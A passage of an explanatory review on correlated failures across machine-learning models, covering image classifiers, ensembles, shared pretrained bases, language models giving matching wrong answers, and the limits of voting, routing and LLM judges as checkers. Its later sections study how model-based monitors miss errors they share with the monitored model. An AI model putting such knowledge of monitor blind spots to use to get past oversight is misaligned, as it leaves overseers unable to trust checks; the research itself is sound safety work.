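Geirhos and colleagues compared 16 networks, all trained on ImageNet, with people who saw each image for a fifth of a second. Many of the images were deliberately strange, such as line drawings, black silhouettes, and pictures that combined the shape of one object with the surface texture of another.

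The networks agreed with each other more than people did. The highest agreement score, 0.79, was between two networks of different designs, one with 18 layers and the other with 121, on line drawings. On the images with conflicting shapes and textures, people scored 0.33 with each other, but ResNet-50 scored only 0.07 with people. CORnet-S, a network modelled on the primate visual system, also scored 0.07 with people, but it scored 0.71 with ResNet-50.

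People didn't fail on the same images, so the networks can't have failed together just because some images are hard for any observer. In Eckhardt and Lee's model, the difficulty function depends on the process that produces the module, and training different networks on ImageNet seems to be nearly the same process each time. An attentive person may be a better backup for a network than another network is, at least on images like these.

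A low $\kappa$ should be interpreted with some care, because a difference in accuracy limits how high $\kappa$ can go. On silhouettes, people were right 75 percent of the time and the networks 54 percent. With those accuracies, $\kappa$ can't exceed 0.56, even if a network fails on every image that a person gets wrong.

Small test sets also make the measure noisy. The line-drawing set has 160 images, and at that size two classifiers that are each right half the time and fail independently can easily score anywhere from −0.15 to 0.15. *Quantifying Uncertainty in Error Consistency* (2025) concludes that the gap between people and machines is probably real, but that the measure is too noisy to separate one model from another. The gap remains in newer vision models. *LAION-C* (2025), which uses a different set of images, reports that their consistency with people is between 0.15 and 0.45.

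### Photographs that defeat many networks

For *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) collected ordinary, unaltered photographs that networks get wrong. They downloaded photographs that users of sites such as iNaturalist and Flickr had labelled. They kept only those that two ResNet-50 networks both mislabelled, with each network giving the correct label a probability of at most 15 percent. They then picked clear pictures by hand. For dragonflies, the networks' filter reduced 81,413 photographs to 8,925, and the final set contains 80 of them. The whole collection, ImageNet-A, has 7,500 photographs in 200 categories.

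Typical networks correctly classify at least 90 percent of ordinary photographs from these categories. They did very badly on ImageNet-A, including networks that had not been used in the filtering.

| Classifier | Accuracy on ImageNet-A |
|---|---|
| ResNet-50, trained again from scratch | 2% |
| DenseNet-121, a different design | about 2% |
| ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50 | 6% |
| ResNet-50, with ten times as many training images | 11% |
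| DeiT-base, a transformer (a very different design) | 28% |
| People (estimate) | about 90% |

Many of the errors look like shortcuts. Networks associated hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds, snow with shovels and wood with nails. Pretraining a network on a collection of scenes didn't help (its accuracy was 1.6 percent), though researchers had expected this to give it different features.

Hendrycks and colleagues chose photographs that ResNet-50 had misclassified, so only the other networks' failures are evidence that separately trained classifiers fail on the same images. If those failures had been independent of ResNet-50's, DenseNet-121 would still have been right about 90 percent of the time, because the selection would not have made the photographs any harder for it.

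But the accuracies don't show how often networks fail together in ordinary use. The filter removed 89 percent of the dragonfly photographs, and the researchers then kept fewer than one in 100 of the rest. They also required the filtering networks to be badly wrong, so retraining those networks from a different random start would be less likely to correct the errors. Because ResNet-50 did the filtering, the collection is probably harder for similar networks than for others, so part of the transformer's lead may come from how the images were selected.

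An alarm that flags low-confidence predictions has a similar weakness. Hendrycks and colleagues made another collection, ImageNet-O, from photographs of objects outside the networks' training categories, choosing ones that ResNet-50 labelled with high confidence. They then tried using other networks' confidence to separate these photographs from ones of the training categories. The results were close to guessing for DenseNet-121 and only a little better for DeiT-base.

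Deliberately altered images often fool several networks too, so an attacker may not need access to the target network. But this varies with the kind of alteration. Hendrycks and colleagues note that most images with small, calculated distortions fool only networks from the same family as the one the attacker used, whereas their natural photographs reduced the accuracy of every family they tested.

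### Averaging several networks

A deep ensemble averages the predicted probabilities of several neural networks, usually copies of one design trained from different random starts. The average is often more accurate than any single member, even though the members share most of their errors. On an image where most members give no class a high probability, one that gives the correct class a high probability can decide the result.

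The gain depends directly on how much the members differ. The Brier score measures the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the right answer, so lower is better. For an ensemble,

$$\text{score of the ensemble} = \text{average score of the members} - \text{variance of their predictions}.$$

Suppose one network gives the correct one of two labels a probability of 0.9 and another gives it 0.5. Their Brier scores, where lower is better, are 0.02 and 0.50, which average 0.26. An ensemble that averages their probabilities gives the correct label 0.7 and scores 0.18. This is better than the average score by 0.08, the variance of the networks' probabilities summed over both labels, but worse than the better network's 0.02.

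Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022) found in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?* that an ensemble was no more robust to unfamiliar images than a single, larger network that did equally well on familiar ones. Many researchers had expected ensembles to be especially useful on unusual images, because members tend to disagree more on them. The team tested this on photographs that differed from the training images, including new collections and pictures with artificial blur or fog. Ensembles beat their own members on these photographs. But a single network's accuracy on familiar images predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones, and the ensembles followed the same pattern.

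In one comparison, four small networks and one wider network had nearly the same Brier score, about 0.08 on familiar images and 0.21 on a new collection. Their improvements over a single small network were also strongly correlated across images, at 0.81 on the familiar collection and 0.76 on the new one. So disagreement between small networks seems to mark images that a bigger network would handle better, rather than provide information that only a group can provide.

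Abe and colleagues found the same pattern when they combined networks of different designs. They also found that the networks' extra disagreement on unfamiliar images almost disappears after accounting for each network's own uncertainty. An alarm based on disagreement may therefore add little to one based on that uncertainty.

Ensembles are still a simple way to improve accuracy, and training one network to match them isn't always easy. A single larger network also has no backup if its hardware fails. But these results are averages over thousands of images, so they can't show whether an ensemble would catch a particular rare and dangerous case.

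### Different training data and objectives

Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues found a larger effect when they changed the networks' training data. They compared a ResNet-50 with dozens of other networks, choosing ones with 74 to 78 percent accuracy so that differences in accuracy would not distort the comparison. The figures below are for four of these networks, with the overlap and correlation calculated from the published results.

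| Second network | Main difference from ResNet-50 | Only one is right | Share of ResNet-50's errors that the second network also makes | Error correlation | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | Random start | 8.5% | 83% | 0.76 | 77.3% |
| SimCLR | Training objective | 12.8% | 75% | 0.65 | 78.4% |
| ViT-B/16 | Design | 14.7% | 73% | 0.60 | 78.9% |
| ALIGN | Training data and objective | 23.0% | 53% | 0.37 | 83.4% |

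ALIGN, a model trained to match web images with their captions, labelled the ImageNet photographs without training on ImageNet's labels. As a backup, it would correctly label almost half of the images that ResNet-50 gets wrong, compared with about a sixth for a second ResNet-50. If ALIGN's failures were independent of ResNet-50's, it would correctly label about three-quarters of those images.

CLIP, another network trained with captions, tended to do better on man-made objects, and ResNet-50 on animals and other natural things. Because each was usually more confident where it was right, averaging their predictions often gave the correct answer. Even averaging with a version of CLIP that was only 63 percent accurate slightly improved ResNet-50's results.

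This result seems to conflict with Abe and colleagues' finding that mixing designs adds no extra robustness. But their mixed ensembles were mostly networks trained on the same data, whereas the biggest gains here came from training on different data. The two studies also measured different things. Gontijo-Lopes and colleagues measured accuracy on ordinary ImageNet photographs, not whether the pair handled unfamiliar ones better than an equally accurate single network.

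A single good network also kept its advantage. When the researchers fitted a final layer to ImageNet's labels on top of ALIGN, it alone scored 84.7 percent, more than the earlier pair's 83.4 percent. Adding ResNet-50 raised this only to 85.5 percent, and it lowered the score of the most accurate network they examined from 90.2 to 89.0 percent.

### Models that share a pretrained base

Many developers now start from a pretrained base, which someone else has trained on a huge collection of images, and adapt it to their own task instead of training a whole network. Two products from different companies may therefore share a base. *Quantifying Correlations of Machine Learning Models* (2025) warns that all models adapted from one base are likely to inherit its defects.

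*Different Models, Shared Failures* (Choi, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on medical images. The researchers took 11 public pretrained models, left them unchanged, and trained a small output layer on top of each, four times from different random starts. The models outlined polyps, part of the heart, abnormal areas in brain scans, or one of two parts of the optic nerve. The researchers scored each outline's overlap with a reference outline from 0 to 1 (the Dice score), then calculated how closely two models' scores rose and fell together from image to image.

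| Task | Correlation for the same base or a close sibling | Correlation for other pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Polyps | 0.94 | 0.68 |
| Heart | 0.96 | 0.64 |
| Brain scans | 0.93 | 0.59 |
| Optic cup | 0.87 | 0.31 |
| Optic disc | 0.87 | 0.23 |

Most of the pairs in the middle column have identical bases, so a high correlation is unsurprising. The right-hand column is more useful to someone choosing a backup because it shows that a different base can help a lot on one task and much less on another. A developer therefore has to measure the overlap for the task in question.

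Different pretraining mattered even when the designs were similar. Among five bases with the same broad transformer design, the correlation between models on different bases ranged from 0.24 to 0.78, while the correlation between models on the same base was at least 0.96. Different versions from one family, such as a small and a large model, were usually more alike than models from different families, but much less alike than two models on the same base.

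Image difficulty doesn't seem to explain the gap between same-base pairs and other pairs. Choi and colleagues estimated each image's difficulty from how well a separate group of models did on it. After they adjusted for this, the gap remained, and on average it grew. Where several doctors had drawn outlines, the gap appeared whichever doctor's outlines were the reference, so it doesn't depend on one particular set of labels. Models on the same base also tended to misjudge the same parts of an image.

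To express the cost of shared failures, Choi and colleagues calculated an effective number of models. For $M$ models with an average error correlation of $\rho$, it is

$$M_{\text{eff}} = \frac{M}{1 + (M-1)\rho}.$$

Four models with a correlation of 0.5 have an effective size of 1.6 independent models. Groups of four models, each built on a different base, had average effective sizes between 1.56 and 2.92, depending on the task. Roughly the worst third of all scores counted as failures, so these figures describe common poor results. They could overstate or understate the effective size for rare and severe failures.

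Adapting the base itself, rather than only the layer on top, didn't consistently raise the effective number of models in the tasks where Choi and colleagues tried it. The gap between same-base pairs and other pairs narrowed, but models on different bases sometimes became more alike.

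## Do different language models give the same wrong answers?

Researchers can check whether two language models fail on the same question and, if so, whether they give the same wrong answer. The second check matters because, as Joseph argued about N-version programs, a vote gives a wrong result only if the wrong answers match. If they differ, the system can stop or ask a person.

### What chance predicts

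Most of the evidence comes from multiple-choice exams. Take two models that each answer 80 percent of the questions in a four-option exam correctly. If their failures are independent, both are wrong on 0.2 × 0.2, or 4 percent, of the questions. Each has then picked one of three wrong options, and if they pick at random, their picks match a third of the time. They therefore give the same wrong answer on about 1.3 percent of all questions. With $k$ options, two random wrong answers match with probability

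$$\frac{1}{k-1}.$$

When two models both answer a yes-or-no question wrongly, they always give the same answer. Many safety decisions are yes-or-no questions, such as whether a car should brake or whether a chatbot should refuse a request. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026) point out in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* that agreement alone cannot distinguish a shared error from two correct answers.

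With more options, $1/(k-1)$ is often too low, because models choose some wrong options more often than others. Suppose 70 percent of the wrong answers to a question go to one option, 20 percent to another and 10 percent to the last. Two models that choose independently in these proportions will match 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54 percent, of the time. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tested 38 models on ten sets of questions and found that different models' wrong answers matched at up to 3.2 times the rate of $1/(k-1)$. They therefore calculated a separate chance level for each question from the other models' wrong answers.

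That stricter level is the right one for testing whether two particular models are unusually alike. The uncorrected rate is more useful for a developer who plans to have models vote, because models that choose the same wrong answer can outvote the correct one, whatever their reason for choosing it.

### Agreement among more than 350 models

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of hundreds of models on two public leaderboards, one run by the company Hugging Face and the other, Helm, by Stanford University. On both leaderboards, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer much more often than they would by chance.

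| | Hugging Face | Helm |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 349 | 71 |
| Questions | 12,032 | 14,042 |
| Average agreement when both models are wrong | 42% | 60% |
| Agreement if they chose wrong options at random | 13% | 33% |
| Pairs of models above the random level | 100% | 97.5% |

Some pairs of models made almost identical errors. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's palmyra-x-v3 were both wrong on about 22 percent of the Helm questions, and they gave the same wrong answer to 99.87 percent of those. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models. Someone who bought one as a backup for the other would have gained almost nothing, even though they came from different companies.

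Kim and colleagues then estimated how much features of a pair of models add to its agreement. On Hugging Face, a shared company added 6.6 percentage points and a shared base design another 7.6. On Helm, a shared company added only 2.2 points, and accuracy mattered more. The estimates imply that when two models are each one standard deviation more accurate than average, their agreement rises from 60 to 74 percent on Helm and from 40 to 45 percent on Hugging Face.

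Better models may be converging on the same misconceptions, but the questions could also produce part of the effect. A weak model gets many easy questions wrong for various reasons, while a strong model's remaining errors tend to be on questions with a tempting wrong option. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure does not account for harder questions or for wrong answers that are nearly right. Faulty answer keys would also raise the measured agreement, because two strong models that both give the correct answer would count as sharing a wrong one.

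Strong models can still fail together less often than weak ones, even if they agree more often when both are wrong. Suppose two weak models are both wrong on 20 percent of questions and give the same wrong answer on half of those, while two strong models are both wrong on 5 percent and give the same wrong answer on three-quarters of those. The weak pair gives the same wrong answer on 10 percent of all questions, and the strong pair on 3.75 percent.

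Shared wrong answers distort grading when one model's answers serve as the answer key for the others. In the Helm data, the judging model gave credit for a wrong answer whenever it had made the same mistake. It therefore overrated weaker models, especially those from its own company, and underrated stronger ones.

Kim and colleagues also simulated hiring by having 20 models rate 60 résumés for 30 jobs. They imagined up to 20 employers with the same vacancy, each interviewing the top quarter of applicants. If 20 employers ranked the applicants at random, only 0.3 percent of applicants would get no interview. When each employer used a randomly chosen model, about 20 percent got none. Some of these applicants may really have been unsuitable, so shared failure may not account for the whole figure.

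In another simulation, each employer could hire only one person. Employers got the best applicants when they used the latest model from each AI company. Those models agreed with each other more than randomly chosen models did, but their greater accuracy outweighed the loss of diversity. Employers did worst when they all used the same model. However, the people they hired were more likely to get a job they wanted, because the same applicants received most of the offers and could choose among them.

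### A limit on voting and selection

A vote is only one way to use several models. A router picks one model for each question, and a cascade asks a cheap model first and turns to a stronger one if the first answer looks doubtful. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, gives a limit that applies to all of them. If every model is wrong on a question, then any method that outputs one of their answers is wrong too. Writing $\beta$ for the all-wrong rate, the share of questions on which every model fails,

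$$\text{accuracy} \le 1 - \beta.$$

Only a selector that picks a correct answer whenever there is one would reach this limit. A system that writes a new answer after reading several drafts could in principle exceed it. A system that can decline to answer may also stay safe on questions every model gets wrong.

A test on Colombian law shows how far a vote can fall below the limit. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 305 four-option questions that legal experts had reviewed.

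| Method | Accuracy | Wrong answers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|
| Average of the 15 models | 0.746 | 78 |
| Majority vote | 0.843 | 48 |
| Best single model, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.905 | 29 |
| Perfect selection | 0.984 | 5 |

If the 15 models had failed independently, the vote would have been right about 98 percent of the time. The actual vote still beat 11 of the 15 models, so here too voting mainly helps someone who doesn't know which model is best.

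The vote did worse than the best model partly because it gave the weakest models the same weight as the strongest. The wrong answers also tended to match. Manrique and colleagues report that the models that failed on a question picked the same wrong option 87 percent of the time on average. This figure may overstate the agreement, because if it is the share of failing models that picked the most popular wrong option, two failing models choosing at random would already average 67 percent.

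Votes rarely beat the best model in other tests too. In *Are Diversity Metrics Measuring Diversity?*, Donghwan Kim (2026) tried every possible group of three from pools of 20 to 30 models. The vote beat the group's best member in 10 percent of the groups on one set of questions, 5 percent on another and 0.6 percent on the third. Yet in every group, another member correctly answered at least one question that the best member got wrong.

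Chen built four routers to exploit such differences, but none clearly helped. On a test where the best of 15 models scored 92.3 percent and perfect selection would have scored 96.7, the most successful router achieved about 9 percent of the possible gain, which could easily be chance. Another router was a language model that read each question along with a summary of every model's strengths, and it chose the same model every time. Chen's explanation is that the wording of a question gives little clue to which model will be right when the good ones disagree.

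### Equal correlations, different all-wrong rates

Developers often judge a pool of models by the error correlations between pairs, but these correlations don't determine how often three or more models all fail together. Chen proves this with an example of four equally common questions.

| Question | Models that fail in pool 1 | Models that fail in pool 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | A |
| 2 | A and B | B |
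| 3 | A and C | C |
| 4 | B and C | A, B and C |

In both pools, each model fails on half of the questions and each pair fails together on a quarter of them, as would happen if the models failed independently. Every pairwise correlation is therefore zero, but the all-wrong rate is zero in pool 1 and 25 percent in pool 2.

Oddly, the vote does better in pool 2. Most of the models are wrong on three of the four questions in pool 1, but on only one in pool 2. For any three models, if $D$ is the average rate at which a pair fails together and $F$ is the all-wrong rate, then

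$$P(\text{most models are wrong}) = 3D - 2F.$$

For a given $D$, a majority vote is wrong less often when the shared failures fall on the same few questions. A developer can therefore use the all-wrong rate to see what perfect selection could achieve, but would need to test a majority vote separately.

The same uncertainty affects reliable modules. Suppose that three modules each fail once in 1,000 inputs, and each pair fails together once in 10,000. All three could fail together at any rate from zero to one in 10,000. At zero, the third module works every time the other two fail together, while at one in 10,000 it always fails with them. A developer who has tested the modules only in pairs cannot tell where in this range the rate falls.

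### How often every model failed

Chen measured the all-wrong rate on several kinds of question, using up to 67 models from 21 providers. The models ranged from small open ones to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which were among the strongest at the time.

| Questions | Models | All wrong | Rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths (MATH-500) | 67 | 17 of 330 | 5.2% | 3.0–8.1% |
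| Competitive programming | 18 | 5 of 63 | 7.9% | 2.6–17.6% |
| Graduate science, free response | 18 | 10 of 79 | 12.7% | 6.2–22.0% |
| Graduate science, multiple choice | 52 | 0 of 130 | 0% | up to about 3% |

Chen used the pairwise correlations to predict how often all 67 models would fail the same maths question. The simulation gave each model a hidden score on each question, drawn from a bell curve, and counted a failure when the score was too low. Chen set the correlations between hidden scores so that each pair of models failed together about as often as it really did. All 67 failed on 2.3 percent of simulated questions, equivalent to about 8 of the 330 real ones. In reality, they all failed on 17. A different assumption about how extreme scores cluster raised the simulated figure to 2.6 percent.

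The gap also grew with the size of the pool. A simpler version of the calculation was accurate for two models but too low by a factor of about 2.5 for all 67. Chen infers that there are some questions that every model gets wrong, and that pairwise correlations cannot represent this. The inference is plausible, since the difficulty function could well be close to 1 on a few questions. But it depends heavily on 17 questions, and Chen's 90 percent interval for the factor of 2.5 is 1.7 to 3.4.

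For the science results, Chen took multiple-choice questions from GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science problems, and asked them again without the options. The all-wrong rate rose from about zero to 12.7 percent. The exact figure depends on the grading, which Chen left to a panel of five language models. The rate was 3.8 percent if an answer needed approval from only one of them, and 24.1 percent if it needed approval from all five.

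Lucky guesses could explain much of the difference between the two formats. If 18 models guess at random among four options, all 18 will be wrong on only 0.6 percent of questions, so an all-wrong rate near zero on a multiple-choice test doesn't show that at least one model could answer each question without guessing. A selector couldn't pick out the lucky guess, because nothing would distinguish it from the other guesses. On the Colombian exam, 15 guessing models would include a correct one 98.7 percent of the time, so the 98.4 percent for perfect selection probably overstates the share of questions that at least one model could answer without guessing.

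Chen's figures also don't show whether the models gave the same wrong answers. If 67 models had given dozens of different wrong answers to a maths problem, their disagreement would at least have been a warning.

### Faulty answer keys

An error in the answer key could easily look like a shared failure, because every good model would answer the question correctly and the grader would mark them all wrong.

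Such faults could in principle account for all 17 questions, which are 5.2 percent of the 330. *ASyMOB* (2025) cites earlier work that puts labelling and formatting errors at up to 5 to 10 percent in existing maths tests. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (2025) reports label errors in 15 tests. In one question, a boy brings six balloons to a park and buys three more there. The question asks how many he brought, but the key gives nine instead of six. *ASyMOB* describes a formatting error, a stray comma in the middle of a formula in the key, that would make a program that compares answers reject the correct one. Chen also graded the maths answers by program.

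Selecting the questions that models fail also raises the share of faulty questions. Suppose that 2 percent of a test's questions have a wrong answer key, and that every model truly fails another 3 percent. Then 40 percent of the questions that every model appears to fail have a wrong key. *Hard or Mislabeled?* (2026) found a similar share in a sample of images that researchers had collected because models failed on them, with human annotators judging about 41 percent to be mislabeled.

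The Colombian exam is a rare case in which the researchers examined the questions that every model missed. All five had passed expert review, but one depended on a document the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a point on which legal scholars disagree. In the other two, the correct option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific one. Those two look like real shared mistakes, but the other three provide little evidence about the models' competence.

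Chen reports no such check of the 17 maths questions. The observed rate exceeds the predicted one by only about nine questions, so correcting nine wrong answer keys could remove much of the gap. Some of it might remain, because wrong keys also make pairs of models appear to fail together, and correcting them would lower the prediction too. A mathematician could probably check the 17 answers in an afternoon. The choice of models may also have contributed to the gap. Chen left out the "thinking" versions, which reason at length before answering, and the best remaining model scored only 83.6 percent.

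Faulty tests are less likely to explain the programming result, because Chen kept a problem only if the grader accepted a solution already known to be correct. But the result depends on just five problems.

### From exam questions to rare unsafe inputs

Like corner-case failures, many exam failures are input-bound. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed runs in which models answered each question 50 times. GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80 percent of the time on 77 percent of the science questions. That answer was wrong for 48 percent of those questions, and asking again would rarely have helped.

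People write exam questions to be hard, not to reflect how often each kind of question comes up, so these rates don't apply to ordinary use. The all-wrong rate of 5.2 percent on MATH-500, for example, is not an estimate for the maths requests that users send. The models in these studies also fail on roughly 10 to 50 percent of the questions, and the results don't show whether their failures would overlap more or less if they failed on only one input in 100,000.

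Corner cases are also often difficult in a different way from exam questions. A hard exam question is usually near the limit of what models know or can work out, and stronger models will answer more of them. A corner case can look ordinary and be easy for a person, like the contract that defines a month as 28 days. Models would all misread that contract if they had learned the same assumption about the length of a month. Exam questions with a tempting wrong option are probably the closest equivalent, and there is fairly strong evidence that models make the same errors on those.

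Multiple-choice exams also force a model to pick an answer, whereas in practice it could ask for a missing document. This may exaggerate some failures, but seeing the options also makes a question easier. When Manrique and colleagues asked for written answers instead, no model scored above about 0.45 for correctness on a scale from 0 to 1, and only about half of the laws the models cited were the right ones.

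Studies of other tasks suggest that shared failures also occur outside exams. *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026) tested three models on settling bets about real events using evidence from a search. Each model was right about 82 percent of the time, and a vote among them was right 82.9 percent of the time. If their failures had been independent, the vote would have been right about 91 percent of the time. The study attributes the shortfall mainly to incomplete or misleading evidence. Using different models does little to prevent such failures if they all receive the same bad evidence.

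*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The models' errors had an average correlation of 0.77, while the usual range among human forecasters is 0.1 to 0.3. The human range comes from earlier research, so the comparison is rough, but the gap is large.

These tasks are closer to real use than exams are, though failures on them are still far more common than corner-case failures.

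## Can one language model catch another's mistakes?

Companies often use one language model to check another's work because models are cheaper and faster than people. The checker doesn't have to do the task, so it may be able to catch mistakes in work it couldn't have done. But if both models have the same misconception, the checker will probably accept the resulting mistake.

### Where a checker has to be right

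Bad outputs get past a checker at a rate of

$$P(\text{model fails}) \times P(\text{checker accepts} \mid \text{model fails}).$$

The checker's overall accuracy says little about the second factor. Suppose that a model answers 1,000 questions and gets 100 of them wrong.

| Checker | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Checker's accuracy | Accepted answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
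| Accepts everything | 900 | 100 | 90% | 10% |
| Lenient | 900 | 80 | 92% | 8.2% |
| Strict | 800 | 20 | 88% | 2.4% |

The strict checker is the least accurate of the three, but it is the only one that stops most of the mistakes. It also rejects 100 good answers, which somebody has to review or redo. Accuracy is even less informative when failures are rare. If the model fails once in 1,000 inputs, a checker that accepts everything is 99.9 percent accurate but catches no failures.

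Agreement between two models is hard to interpret for a related reason. Take two models that each answer 10 percent of yes-or-no questions wrongly.

| Both wrong | They agree | Agreed answers that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (independent failures) | 82% | 1.2% |
| 6% | 92% | 6.5% |
| 10% (identical failures) | 100% | 10% |

The more mistakes the models share, the more often they agree, so a high rate of agreement may look reassuring when it should cause concern. Someone who sees only the answers can't tell which row applies.

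### Judges that resemble the models they judge

A judge model tends to give higher marks to models whose mistakes resemble its own. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured this resemblance with a score called CAPA. CAPA builds on error consistency, the measure Geirhos and colleagues used for image classifiers, but counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. It also uses the probability each model assigns to every option, rather than only its top choice.

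If the two models give option $o$ the probabilities $p_1(o)$ and $p_2(o)$, their observed agreement $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the sum of $p_1(o)\,p_2(o)$ over the options, averaged over all questions. For questions with $k$ options, the agreement expected by chance is

$$c_{\text{exp}} = \bar p_1\,\bar p_2 + \frac{(1-\bar p_1)(1-\bar p_2)}{k-1},$$

where $\bar p_1$ and $\bar p_2$ are the average probabilities that the models give to the correct option. The score is then $(c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}})/(1 - c_{\text{exp}})$, as for error consistency.

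Suppose two models are certain of every answer, are each right on 80 percent of four-option questions, and are both wrong on 12 percent. Their error consistency is 0.50 regardless of which wrong answers they give. Their CAPA is 0.54 if they always give the same wrong answer on the questions both miss, and 0.19 if they never do.

Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark written answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. They used multiple-choice versions of the same questions to measure each model's accuracy and its similarity to the judge. On average, the correlation between a judge's marks and a model's similarity to it was 0.84. Part of this correlation is legitimate, because accurate models deserve high marks and also tend to resemble a good judge. After the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation fell to between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the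 judge.

In one case, Qwen2.5-72B acted as the judge and marked as correct 71 percent of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B and 67 percent of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, Qwen2.5-7B scored 41 percent and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51 percent. If the models were no more accurate when they wrote out their answers, the judge accepted at least 50 percent of Qwen2.5-7B's wrong answers and at least 32 percent of Llama-3.1-70B's.

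Goel and colleagues also sorted 130 models from a public leaderboard into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those from other developers in its group. Mistakes were more similar among more accurate models. Question difficulty doesn't seem to explain much of this, because similarity was only slightly higher on harder questions.

The trend suggests that when a strong model fails, an equally strong checker is more likely to make the same mistake. As in the leaderboard study by Kim and colleagues, this doesn't mean that better models fail together more often in total. The evidence is correlational because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to others without also changing its ability. It also comes from multiple-choice tests of models available by early 2025.

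### Why a different model family may not help much

An obvious precaution is to choose a checker from another model family, a line of related models such as Llama or Qwen. Gorbett and colleagues tested how much this helps using 15 open-weight models, whose internal numbers anyone can download, from five families. They gave the models five sets of claims, including statements about arithmetic and film reviews, and counted how often two models accepted the same false claim, which they call false agreement.

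The researchers judged whether a model accepted a claim in two ways. They measured the probability it gave to the answer "yes", and they used a probe, a simple formula that separates true claims from false ones using the model's internal activity. They fitted one kind of probe from the difference between average activity on true and false claims, and another by logistic regression, a standard statistical method.

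With the first kind of probe, pairing models from different families instead of the same family lowered the average error correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but lowered false agreement only from 9.8 to 8.9 percent of false claims. With logistic probes, it lowered the correlation from 0.42 to 0.35 but slightly raised false agreement, from 8.4 to 8.9 percent.

The earlier formula for shared failures explains why. It adds the overlap that the error rates alone would produce to the overlap due to correlation. Choosing a second model from a different family reduces only the latter. Suppose that two models each accept 20 percent of false claims. With a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8 percent of the time. Reducing the correlation to 0.26 lowers this to 8.2 percent, or to 8.7 percent if the new model is slightly less accurate and accepts 22 percent of false claims. Keeping the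 correlation at 0.36 and halving both error rates would lower it to 4.2 percent.

Two of the five families had only one model each, and those two models were less accurate than average. They appeared only in mixed pairs, which made mixing look worse. Gorbett and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with the other three families.

| Probe | Pair | Expected from error rates alone | Added by correlation | False agreement |
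|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of averages | Same family | 4.9% | 4.9% | 9.8% |
| Difference of averages | Different families | 5.1% | 3.8% | 8.9% |
| Logistic | Same family | 3.8% | 4.6% | 8.4% |
| Logistic | Different families | 4.1% | 4.3% | 8.4% |

Using a model from a different family still helped by no more than about one percentage point. Results for individual pairs of models ranged from 0.5 to 29 percent, so measuring a particular pair is far more useful than checking which companies made the models.

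Accuracy also explains why the probes did better than the models' own answers. When the researchers made both equally ready to say "yes", false agreement was 13.3 percent for answers and 9.1 percent for probes that used the difference of averages. Error rates alone would produce 9.3 percent for answers and 5.4 percent for these probes. Correlation added nearly the same amount to each, 4.0 and 3.7 percentage points.

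Correlation matters much more for corner cases, because it accounts for almost all shared failures when failures are rare. If two models each fail on one input in 1,000, lowering the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces their shared failures by 28 percent, from about one in 2,800 inputs to one in 3,800. That is a worthwhile gain, but if the models failed independently, they would both fail on only one input in a million.

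The experiment is also simpler than most real checking. Both models judged fixed claims, whereas a checker usually reads another model's output. The researchers also switched off step-by-step reasoning in models that offered it.

### Finding shared errors without an answer key

Measuring false agreement normally requires knowing which claims are false, and nobody has a complete list of these when a model is in use. Gorbett and colleagues get around part of this problem with pairs of opposite claims, for example that 61 is smaller than 72 and that 61 is larger than 72. Exactly one claim in each pair is true, so a tester can tell that a model that accepts both is wrong about one of them without working out which.

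If two models each accept both claims in a pair, one of which must be false, they have both accepted the same false claim. The share of pairs where this happens is therefore the minimum rate at which the models agree on something false. Gorbett and colleagues call it the consistency floor.

The check misses any shared error in which at least one of the models is consistent. Suppose the correct answer is "smaller", but both models accept "larger" and reject "smaller". Their answers are as consistent as those of two models that got the arithmetic right, so the check doesn't count the error. If two models both accept the false claim in 10 of 100 pairs, and in six of those they also both accept the true claim, the check gives a floor of 6 percent, while the actual rate of shared error is 10 percent.

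How much false agreement the floor captures depends heavily on the models. For the models' own answers, it captured 71 to 98 percent, depending on the set of claims, partly because the models answered "yes" too readily and so often contradicted themselves. Correcting for this tendency lowered the range to 30 to 78 percent. For the probes, the range was 5 to 77 percent. Training a model to be consistent would lower the floor even if the model made just as many mistakes.

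Gorbett and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, no analysis of two models' answers can distinguish models that are consistently wrong together from models that are right. The rate at which both models accept the same claim is the only upper limit the answers place on their shared errors, and it is usually far too high to be useful.

Checking for contradictions is seriously limited in corner cases caused by a shared assumption. Suppose a contract defines a month as 28 days and a payment is due three months after March 1. The correct due date is May 24, but two models that assume calendar months will both reject "The payment is due before June" and accept "The payment is due in June or later". Their answers are consistent, so the check finds no error.

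The two claims in each pair must also contradict each other. If both can be true, a model that accepts both may be right, and the floor is no longer a guaranteed minimum.

To look for some of the remaining errors, testers can rank the claims that both models accept by how close the probes came to rejecting them. Gorbett and colleagues found that about 23 percent of the claims in the top tenth were false, compared with 10 percent in a random selection. The better of the two probes ranked the claims slightly better alone, so adding the second model did not help. But testers need claims already labeled true or false to know which probe is better.

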